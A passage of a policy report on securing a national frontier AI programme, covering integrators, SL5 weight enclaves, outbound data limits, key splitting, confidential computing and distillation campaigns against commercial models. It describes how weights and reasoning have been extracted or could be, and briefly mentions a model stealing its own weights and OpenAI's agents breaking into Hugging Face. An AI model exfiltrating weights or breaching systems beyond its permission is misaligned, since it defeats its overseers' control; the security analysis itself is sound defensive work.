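If separate performers had done the work, the data team would have checked its batches and the algorithm team would have run its code on a small model, and neither would have found a problem. The experiment that settled the question required the data, the code and several checkpoints of the full model in one place.

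A mistake in one part can also look like a fact about another. In 2020 OpenAI researchers estimated that a developer with 100 times the computing budget should train a model about 29 times as large on about 3.5 times as much data. DeepMind researchers repeated the exercise in 2022 and concluded that the model and the data should each grow about tenfold. Later work traced most of the disagreement to technical choices, including how each team had counted the computing in the last layer and tuned the optimiser for models of different sizes. A data performer ordered to follow the first estimate would have collected roughly a third of the data that the second required, and could not have discovered the error from inside its own compartment.

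Small test runs reduce this problem. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing to accurately predict the model's final error rate on internal code that was not in the training data. A programme could therefore settle many choices on small models, which are less dangerous to share. But OpenAI also found that some specific abilities remained hard to predict, and PaLM's jumps did not show up in smaller models. These examples are several years old, and laboratories now publish much less about their large runs, so outsiders can't tell how far prediction has improved.

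### A programme of 100 cost units

Suppose a programme costs 100 units: 15 for data, 25 for algorithm research, 45 for pretraining and 15 for post-training. Four performers each do one stage on their own premises and pass the result on. These figures are invented and leave out the small cost of running the finished model.

The data performer lacks 85 of the 100 units of work needed for the complete capability, and the algorithm performer lacks 75. The pretraining operator receives the data and the code, so it starts out lacking 60. By the end of its run it also holds the base model and lacks only 15. The post-training performer receives the base model and does the last 15 units itself, so it ends up with the complete capability even if the programme hired it for one modest task.

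Suppose both training stages take place in a government facility. The performers send in data, code and training tasks, and the weights never leave.

| Participant | Lacks, with each stage on the performer's premises | Lacks, with both training stages in a government facility |
|---|---|---|
| Data performer | 85 | 85 |
| Algorithm performer | 75 | 75 |
| Pretraining operator | 15 | Nearly 100 |
| Post-training performer | 0 | At least 85 |
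| Government facility | Not involved | 0 |

The company that used to run pretraining now contributes only software and advice on running the machines, so it leaves with very little. Collusion also becomes less dangerous. If the data, algorithm and post-training performers pooled what they had, they would hold 55 units and would still have to do the whole 45-unit pretraining run. In the first arrangement, any group that includes the post-training performer already has everything it needs.

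All of this depends on the facility, which now has the only complete capability and must employ the integrator. Its staff must read the code that performers submit, since malicious code could copy weights into an innocent-looking results file, and in doing so they learn the algorithm performer's methods. They must also decide how much to send back when a run goes wrong. An engineer can do little with "run failed at step 40,000", but full logs and sample answers reveal a good deal about the other performers' work. Some debugging will have to happen inside the facility, where visiting engineers will learn more than their own compartment allows.

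The arrangement is also only as secure as the facility, which gives a thief a single target instead of several companies to choose between.

### Choosing the integrator

A leading AI company could start soonest, since it already does this work for its own models. It also has a complete capability, so appointing it would not create a new holder of one, at least for the present generation of models. But it would learn its rivals' methods, so they would probably send their second-best. If the programme chooses a company, it should bar that company from supplying the parts it selects and keep the integration team from working on its commercial models for a fixed period, though the company would be reluctant to lend its best people on those terms.

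A government agency has no product to sell and answers to Congress, but it would probably face the staff shortages that led the Army to hire Boeing. The Coast Guard's decision to take integration back suggests that an agency can build up the necessary staff after a failure. But ships and aircraft change slowly, and if an agency needed three years to learn the job, frontier training might have changed completely by then.

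A national laboratory is an option between these two. The government owns most of the Department of Energy's laboratories, while contractors employ the staff. The laboratories have cleared scientists, secure buildings and large computers. Federal contracting rules already give research centres of this type unusual access to other companies' proprietary data, provided they stay free of conflicts of interest. This is close to what an integrator needs. However, no national laboratory is known to have trained a frontier model, and a laboratory could hardly match the industry's pay. It would have to borrow engineers from the companies, and they would eventually return with what they had learned. Even so, a laboratory that runs the facility under an agency that approves major decisions looks like the best of these options for a single country. It keeps the weights away from every performer and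 gives the agency an integrator with no model of its own to sell.

Several states could also share control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, models the project on Intelsat, the organisation through which countries ran a shared satellite network from 1964. The United States would have 52 percent of the board's votes, enough to win most decisions. Releasing the weights, deploying a model or changing the project's basic aims would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine countries the proposal names. The weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, two-thirds of whom would be needed to decrypt them, and leaders in every founding country could shut down the data centres.

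Such a board decides what happens to the model but doesn't assemble it. Under Forethought's proposal, one or more companies would develop the model under contract, so a company, or a team drawn from several, would still put the parts together. Intelsat had a similar arrangement in its early years, when the American company Comsat managed the satellites for all the members. Encrypting the finished weights makes it harder for one government to seize them, but the developers need readable weights during training. Forethought also concedes that an international project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one and that having more participants could make security harder.

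Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of middle powers that would share pretraining, partly because no member could easily afford it alone. In the 100-unit example, every country that received the base model would lack at most 15 units. Giving every member a copy is the opposite of a programme in which no participant has a complete capability, though it may be a sensible goal for those countries.

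All these choices depend on how many frontier projects there should be, because each one needs its own integrator. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Tom and Rose compare having one Western project with having several. A single project would give thieves fewer security systems to test, and it could draw on the government's best protection. But it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to protect than the separate projects would. They conclude that the effect on theft is unclear.

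Tom and Rose are more worried about power. If there were only one project, almost everyone who could recognise a hidden change to the model might work for the people who ordered it, whereas several projects would leave outside experts who understand the technology and have a reason to expose wrongdoing. A single project could adopt checks and balances, but its leaders could abandon them later, whereas a project can't remove its competitors by changing its own rules. Tom and Rose tentatively think centralisation would do more harm than good, though they say nobody should be confident either way. Forethought's proposal leans towards one international project instead, and relies on the member states to restrain one another.

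Merging the laboratories would also remove fewer complete capabilities than it seems to. If four companies became one programme, three integration teams could close, but their members would still remember how to build a frontier model. The programme would also lose the easiest way to check its remaining integrator's claims, which is to ask a competitor. It could pay a second team to repeat some of the integrator's experiments, as the Pentagon's own cost analysts did with the Army's estimates, but that team would need access to nearly everything as well.

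## Guarding the finished model

Once a programme has trained its model in a single facility, the weights contain most of its secrets. Unless it has divided the weights so that no complete copy ever exists, it has to control who can reach the file that holds them, what software can read it and how much data can leave the building.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* provides the usual scale for this kind of protection. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each of the five grades of attacker that RAND later reused in its ISL scale. A developer at SL3 should be able to stop a criminal gang, but a determined state could probably still steal the weights.

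Much of RAND's immediate advice to developers is to reduce exposure by keeping every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and strengthening the software through which everyone else uses the model. To defend against the most capable states, RAND recommends starting early on three projects that take years: isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and hardware that runs a model without ever releasing its weights.

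Laboratories reveal little about their own security levels. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security measures for its model Claude Opus 4, including limits on outbound data. The measures were meant to protect against criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not against the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That is closest to SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a RAND level for each dangerous ability a model might acquire, but doesn't show which levels the company has achieved. No leading laboratory appears to have claimed SL5.

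### Weight enclaves

The most detailed public design for SL5 comes from a non-profit task force founded in March 2025, whose members include security engineers from the laboratories. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), covers only the requirements that take years to prepare. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic helped with the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

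The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can link several sites, all built to a version of the government's standard for SCIFs. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose it.

The weight enclaves are inside that network and contain every computer that works directly on a protected model's weights, whether to train the model, run it or study its internal workings. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only software that the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody can open an interactive coding session there. Research agents can still write and run new code in confined environments outside the enclave.

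Only people with the highest of five vetting grades may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. At least one of these custodians must also take part in approving any operation on the weights.

An attacker could also use incoming data to corrupt a model during training or give it hidden instructions while it works. The draft therefore requires a separate holding area where software screens all outside data and people review at least a sample of anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. They also leave out measures specifically against a model that tries to steal its own weights, although they expect later versions to include some. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four months after the draft appeared, which makes that gap look more urgent.

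### How long a stolen file takes to leave

Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave per second. Software can't raise the limit, so it still applies if an intruder takes over every computer inside undetected. The draft lets each organisation set its own limit, which must be low enough to make stealing its models impractically slow.

Take a file of 2.1 terabytes, about the size of Mistral Large 4 at two bytes per weight, and a limit of 100 kilobytes per second:

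2,100,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 21,000,000 seconds, or about 243 days

The next table adds other limits and the 610-gigabyte compressed version of that model.

| Outbound limit | Full file | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 125 megabytes per second (an ordinary gigabit connection) | 4.7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 24 days | 7 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 243 days | 71 days |
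| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.7 years | 1.9 years |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection, which would stop all legitimate work and be easy to notice. With a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, a thief who hid the compressed copy in 5 percent of the traffic would need nearly four years. But two enclaves with copies of the same model double the allowance, since a thief could take half the file from each. The programme should set one limit for all its enclaves together and base it on the smallest useful version of the model.

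The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output people need. At roughly four bytes per token, 100 kilobytes per second allows 25,000 tokens per second, or 500 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens per second each. That might be enough for a research group. A public service writing a million answers at once would need 200 megabytes per second, and at that rate the full weights file could leave in under three hours. Thiergart and colleagues have internal use in mind, mainly at a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. They suggest saving capacity by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves, or by sending out only the plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would carry out.

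Limiting data transfer over the cable does not stop someone from carrying the model out on a drive, so the enclave still depends on its doors, custodians and equipment checks.

### Training across several enclaves

The outbound limit causes the most trouble for training at more than one site. Enclaves in different buildings may not connect directly, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. A single DiLoCo update is about as large as the model, so sending one at 100 kilobytes per second would take most of a year.

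Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning could instead run at several sites, with couriers exchanging updates once a day. A 90-day run would have at most 90 exchanges, and it is unclear how well a frontier model would learn that way. They also ask for evidence on whether long-distance connections can be made safe against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If the connections can't be made safe, they expect their rule to severely limit or prevent training across distant sites. A programme planning to divide pretraining among contractors' data centres would need an answer before signing the leases.

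### Keys that take three custodians

Encryption protects a stored copy of the weights, but anyone with the key can decrypt it. A programme can split the key among *n* custodians so that any *k* of them can unlock the file and any smaller group learns nothing about the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 42 and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. The programme picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, and calculates 42 + 5*x* + 3*x*² for each custodian, where *x* is the custodian's number from 1 to 5. The arithmetic wraps round at 101, as a clock does at 12, so 110 becomes 9.

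| Custodian (*x*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 50 | 64 | 84 | 9 | 41 |

The programme then erases the original key and the two random numbers. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind, so any three custodians can work out its value at *x* = 0, which is the key. For custodians 1, 2 and 3 the sum is:

(3 × 50) − (3 × 64) + 84 = 42

Custodians 1 and 2 together know only that the key is 150 − 192 plus a third share, which they don't have. That share could be any number from 0 to 100, and each would give a different key, so they can't rule out any key. Real keys are far longer, but the method is the same.

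If each custodian has a 10 percent chance of secretly working for a foreign service, and those chances are independent, the chance that at least three of the five do, enough to open the file, is about 0.9 percent. If each custodian had the whole key, one spy would be enough, and the chance of at least one is 41 percent. The split also protects against loss, because the programme can still open the file after two custodians die or resign. However, three custodians who refuse together can lock everyone out. Custodians should come from different offices, since five people who report to one director may act as one.

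This works well for backups, old checkpoints and drives in transit, but not for a model in use. The custodians must unlock the weights to run the model, and the weights stay readable in the chips' memory for as long as the model is answering requests. An administrator with access to that memory could copy them without the custodians' approval or knowledge.

### Protecting weights while the model runs

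Confidential computing tries to close that gap by making the chip itself keep secrets from the computer it is plugged into. In the arrangement Thiergart and colleagues want, it works roughly like this:

1. The chip starts up and checks that its built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. It produces a signed record of its identity and software, using a key fixed in the hardware during manufacture. This is called attestation.
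3. Whoever holds the encrypted weights checks the record before sending them.
4. The chip blocks the host computer from its memory, and only then decrypts the weights.
5. It encrypts everything that leaves, including data going to neighbouring chips.

A programme could combine this with split keys by having custodians release their shares only to chips that pass the check in step 3. An administrator of the host computer would then see only encrypted data.

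Current chips don't fully do this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected part of the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a failure there exposes the weights. The manufacturers' security claims also exclude physical attacks, which a state that has recruited a technician could attempt. In October 2025 academic researchers described one such attack, TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys using a device that cost under $1,000 and sat between a server's processor and its memory. The keys also let them fake the attestation that protects work on Nvidia's chips.

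Signed code can leak as well. Suppose one approved operation copies a block of numbers into a results area and another sends out the contents of that area. Each is harmless alone, but a compromised host could run them in an order that sends out the weights. The chip could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the programme could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks. It can start doing this without the chipmaker's help, but the merging makes its software more complicated.

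RAND proposed a secure weight module that would take in questions and give out answers but have no command for exporting the model's weights. It would work like the hardware security modules in which banks keep cryptographic keys, which are tamper-resistant devices that use a key on request but never reveal it. A bank's key is only a few dozen bytes, though, while a frontier model needs terabytes of memory and several powerful chips, so the module might be the size of a server rack and would need cooling and repairs. It would also suit a finished model better than one that researchers are still changing.

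For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and elsewhere to rank possible projects. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a secure weight module, which still has to be designed and built, ranked eighth. Some of the researchers work for a company that could profit from the recommendations, but their disclosed conflicts mostly concern testing and auditing services and give little reason to doubt the hardware rankings.

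### The delivery of o3 to Los Alamos

Frontier weights have already moved from a company to a classified government computer. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that OpenAI would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer shared by the three American nuclear-weapons laboratories. OpenAI described the plan in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* and named Microsoft as a partner.

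Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026, reports in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model there in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. He doesn't name anyone who saw them arrive. On August 28 that year, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on the Venado supercomputer but didn't describe how the weights had travelled. The two accounts also differ slightly on when Venado joined its classified network. Keating says it was in August, after a period of general scientific use, while the laboratory says only "earlier this year".

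Briefcases are a sensible way to carry a file of this size, and much like the encrypted drives in the SL5 draft. But neither account mentions whether OpenAI encrypted the weights, who held the keys or whether anyone at Los Alamos can copy the file. Those details would show how much control a company keeps over weights it has handed to a government. The delivery did create another complete copy, held by a second organisation. OpenAI was already selling access to o3, so its theft would have harmed the company less than the theft of an unreleased model.

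### How soon SL5 could be ready

Thiergart and colleagues think laboratories can have SL5 within reach by 2028 or 2029, and want any laboratory to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. They argue that most of the delay comes from things an organisation can order early, such as secure buildings and chips with the right features, and that engineers can adapt existing government methods to AI work. Laboratory security staff were involved, which gives the plan some credibility.

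There are also good reasons to think it will take longer, some of them from the same draft. Chipmakers need years to add security features, and laboratories can't impose them on a finished design. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data. Gekker and colleagues say the gap between the use of AI and its security is still widening, and argue that states pose threats no company can handle alone.

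Even if the optimists are right, SL5 could arrive too late, because a laboratory could have the model before it has the secure building. The draft is meant for a laboratory that has nearly automated AI research. It cites OpenAI, which expects to reach that point by 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, who has suggested it might be only a year or two away.

A programme can use existing equipment to destroy spare copies, split the keys to its backups and limit outbound data. For its first few models, though, it would probably have to use chips that still depend on the host computer, so it should vet everyone who maintains those computers as strictly as it vets the custodians.

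## Leakage through the model's outputs

Even a programme that vets its custodians carefully can lose much of a model's ability through the model's answers, which have to leave the building for the model to be useful. Under the outbound limit in the earlier example, sending out a full weights file would take months, but about 25,000 tokens of answers can leave every second. Anyone who collects enough of those answers can train another model on them.

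In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. Someone who can only query a model doesn't have a complete capability, because the programme can cut off their access. But if they first train a good student on the model's answers, they keep part of the ability after losing access.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google gave the method its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to replace large, slow models with small ones. Their idea was that a model's near misses contain information too. A network that reads handwritten digits gives each digit a score *z*, and this formula turns the scores into probabilities:

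probability of digit *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all the digits

*T* is called the temperature. Suppose an image of a 2 gets scores of 10 for "2", 5 for "7" and 2 for "3", and the scores for the other digits are low enough to ignore. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3, 0.7 and 0.03 percent, so the student learns little except that the answer is 2. At a temperature of 5, the probabilities are 64, 23 and 13 percent, so the student also learns that this 2 looks somewhat like a 7.

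On 10,000 test images of digits, the large network made 67 errors and a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The small network made only 74 when it learned from the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to guess "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test.

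Commercial language models usually return text without a full set of probabilities, so the student model trains on the teacher's text. Reasoning models made this text much more valuable for training. A single number in answer to a hard mathematics question gives the student almost nothing to imitate, but the reasoning behind it may run to thousands of tokens and contain every step. Distillers therefore value these transcripts more than final answers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

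Compartments inside a laboratory don't prevent leakage through the model's outputs. In RAND's example, a rival who queries the finished model never learns the ALPINE team's recipe, but can still copy some of the ability the recipe produced. The rival needs no weights, training data or code, and no contact with anyone on an access list.

### The campaigns described in 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories through distillation (Taipei Times, 2026). According to The News, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters. In written testimony that April, Yusuf Mahmood told the committee that Google, Anthropic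 and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies, which together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven companies and gives totals for five of them.

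| Company and period | Exchanges | Accounts reported | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot, reported in February | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Reasoning, tool use, coding, vision |
| MiniMax, reported in February | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 | Coding and tool use |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding and multi-turn conversation |
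| Alibaba, May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot, May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 | Reasoning |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning |

Some of the account totals cover only part of the period. The exchanges served several purposes. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models, apparently to harvest customers' conversations.

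MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic released a new model in early 2026. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. But it competes with these companies, and it uses the campaigns to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

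The US government supports the main accusation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

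Some details in the advisory conflict with the models' release dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but Anthropic and OpenAI released those two models in the second half of 2025. DeepSeek had already published the original V3 and R1 by then, so the two models could have contributed only to later versions.

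China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called an earlier White House statement "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that in September China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

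### Government action

The White House statement was a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported it in April. The government planned to share information about the campaigns with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences.

Congress has considered at least two bills. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urges it to pass H.R. 8283, which she calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and wants sanctions on the laboratories involved. The milder AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in late October, would give the standards agency NIST 180 days to work with companies on defining distillation attacks and on voluntary standards for preventing them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*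 (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

Yeni Şafak reports that in November the chairmen of two House committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work. A ban would shrink the American market for distilled models, but a company that wanted the ability for its own use could keep copying.

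### What the answers would cost

Anthropic's five totals for March to July add up to about 190 million exchanges, enough for a rough estimate of what the exchanges would cost at list price. The length of an average answer is the biggest unknown. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests about 1,000 tokens, but long coding tasks could easily produce 10,000. The estimate below also assumes $25 per million output tokens, Anthropic's list price for Opus 4.6, one of the models Alibaba targeted.

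190 million exchanges × 1,000 tokens × $25 per million tokens = $4.75 million

190 million exchanges × 10,000 tokens × $25 per million tokens = $47.5 million

Alibaba's share would be between $3.8 million and $38 million. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025) put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion. At full price, the answers the five companies took would together have cost between 0.5 and 5 percent as much as one such run. That percentage is probably lower now because frontier runs have grown.

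The estimate leaves out the text sent to the model, which can cost as much as the answers in long coding sessions. But the companies may have paid much less than list price, since Anthropic describes stolen credit cards and access keys, and the agencies describe subscriptions bought in bulk and shared.

Training a student model on the answers takes little additional computing. A student with 52 billion active parameters, like Mistral Large 4, would need about 6 × 10²² operations to learn from 190 billion tokens, roughly an eighth of the computing used in the volunteer-run Covenant-72B project. Pretraining the student takes more, but a distiller can skip that step by starting from a base model that anyone can download.

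### How far students fall short

Distillation copies only how a model responds to the questions someone asks it. The student's developer doesn't get the teacher's training recipe, datasets or record of failed experiments, so they may be little closer to building a model better than the teacher. The student can inherit hidden traits from the teacher, but Anthropic says the teacher's safeguards against misuse don't transfer.

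Early imitations were weaker than they looked. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the imitations had mainly learned ChatGPT's style, and in tests of knowledge and ability they closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover well.

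Training on reasoning transcripts gave better results. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several student models of its 671-billion-parameter R1 model. It trained them on about 800,000 selected examples, most of which included R1's full reasoning. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
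|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Same size, trained directly | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student in the table scored about nine-tenths as high as R1 with a twentieth of the parameters, and much higher than the same-sized model that had no teacher. The conditions were favourable because DeepSeek owned the teacher and could see all its reasoning. Two benchmarks are also weak evidence of how a student handles unfamiliar work. Kratsios similarly argued that the Chinese models seem comparable only on "select benchmarks", according to ASIS International, and that their abilities might not last as defences improved.

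The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), however, relays an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee adds that anyone could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing.

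Anthropic also reports from its own research that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Hinton's experiment with the missing 3s is a very simple example of the same effect. If Anthropic is right, a programme can't protect a dangerous ability just by having its model refuse questions about it.

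### Recovering weights through the public interface

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes an attack in which queries also revealed actual weights from models' final layers. The final layer turns a model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token.

Researchers recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo (how many numbers pass from one layer to the next), which OpenAI had kept secret. They estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. They told the affected companies before publication, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

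The final layer holds a small share of a large model's parameters, about 930 million of 671 billion (0.14 percent) in DeepSeek's V3, whose weights are public. No public work appears to have recovered the inner layers of a large commercial model this way. The attack is a good reason for a programme to return only text and to review any feature that exposes the model's internal scores, but distillation is the greater danger.

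### The defences and their costs

Hiding a model's reasoning denies distillers the most useful training material. OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning since o1 in 2024, and Claude now gives a summary and returns the original only in encrypted form. Anthropic describes one company that tried to get around this with more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

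Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that newer measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. These measures include limits on moving protected reasoning between accounts and two classifiers that look for attempts to extract it. *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, points out that Anthropic measured the reduction itself, on its own service, and that distillers may have moved to other providers.

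Some of the burden falls on legitimate customers. Developers who edit earlier parts of a conversation have had to change their software, and Anthropic warns that the temporary workaround can use many more output tokens. Its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. If that rate applies to individual requests, a customer who sends a million a month could have up to 1,000 blocked by mistake. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests.

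Rate limits protect a public service less than one might expect, because an attacker can spread requests across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 requests a day per account, or one every 100 seconds, which a busy software company could easily exceed.

Account checks can catch a network of accounts that individual rate limits miss. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic links accounts by their payment methods, timing and similar requests, and asks suspicious users to prove their identity. It also reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign's start. But one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Account checks also can't stop a laboratory from buying conversations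 that a real customer has already had. Martindale considers these purchases a harder problem than direct attacks.

Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. At Opus 4.6 prices, each trillion tokens would have brought in between $5 million (if all input) and $25 million (if all output).

A provider can also give suspected distillers worse answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to alter these answers subtly. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Yash Savani and colleagues, 2025) showed with small models that changing how a model chooses its words can make models trained on its output considerably worse, but stronger changes also made the original model less accurate. If the provider wrongly suspects an honest user, that user also gets worse answers and may not know it.

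*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* criticises Anthropic for a related practice, limiting its Fable model's help with frontier model development without telling anyone. For some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, Anthropic switches to a weaker model and tells the user. The essay argues that nobody can draw a clear line between frontier model development and other AI research, including safety research.

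Withholding a model from release is the most thorough defence. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. Strong safeguards on a released model gave narrower protection. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up, and switched to models with weaker safeguards. But the NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

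A company that withholds a model loses the income from it, and outsiders can't examine what the model can do. Zhipu's progress also suggests that the benefit of withholding may not last long. As far as Anthropic could tell, Zhipu matched Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits without querying the model.

### Performers who need to query the model

Performers in a national programme may need to use the model to write code, check data or test their own work. The programme knows who they are and can give each person a named account, which avoids most problems with false identities. But a performer with its own commercial model has a strong reason to distil the programme's model, and already has the base model and computing power to do so.

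A limit on requests offers only moderate protection. Suppose a performer has 100 engineers who each make 100 requests a day. In 80 working days they would collect 800,000 answers, as many examples as DeepSeek used to train R1's student models, without anyone doing anything unusual. A limit low enough to prevent that would stop the engineers from using the model for ordinary programming.

The programme can reduce leakage further by limiting what each answer contains. An evaluation contractor could submit a test of 10,000 questions and receive only a right or wrong mark for each, which is 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. Full answers of 1,000 tokens each would come to about 40 megabytes and would be good training material. With only these marks, the contractor would have trouble finding out why the model failed, so a few of its staff may need to read a sample of the answers inside the facility.

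For coding work, engineers need complete answers but not the reasoning behind them. The programme could keep the conversation logs on its own servers, give performers only the finished code and forbid them to train on it. Silently altering answers is a poor choice here, because an engineer may build a subtle error into the training software. If the programme suspects someone, it can suspend their account and ask what they were doing.

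Secrets can leak through the questions people ask a model as well as through its answers. When DeepSeek passed its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic received a Chinese technology company's specifications and strategic goals for a flagship AI project. The employee who submitted them thought only DeepSeek would see them. A performer's engineers could make the same mistake with any outside chatbot, so the programme should give them an approved model and block all others on machines that hold compartmented work.

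### How long secrecy keeps a lead

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Casper and colleagues cite 2024 and 2025 estimates of 6 to 12 months. The estimates use different methods, so they don't prove that the gap has halved, but the five months between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model is close to Epoch's figure.

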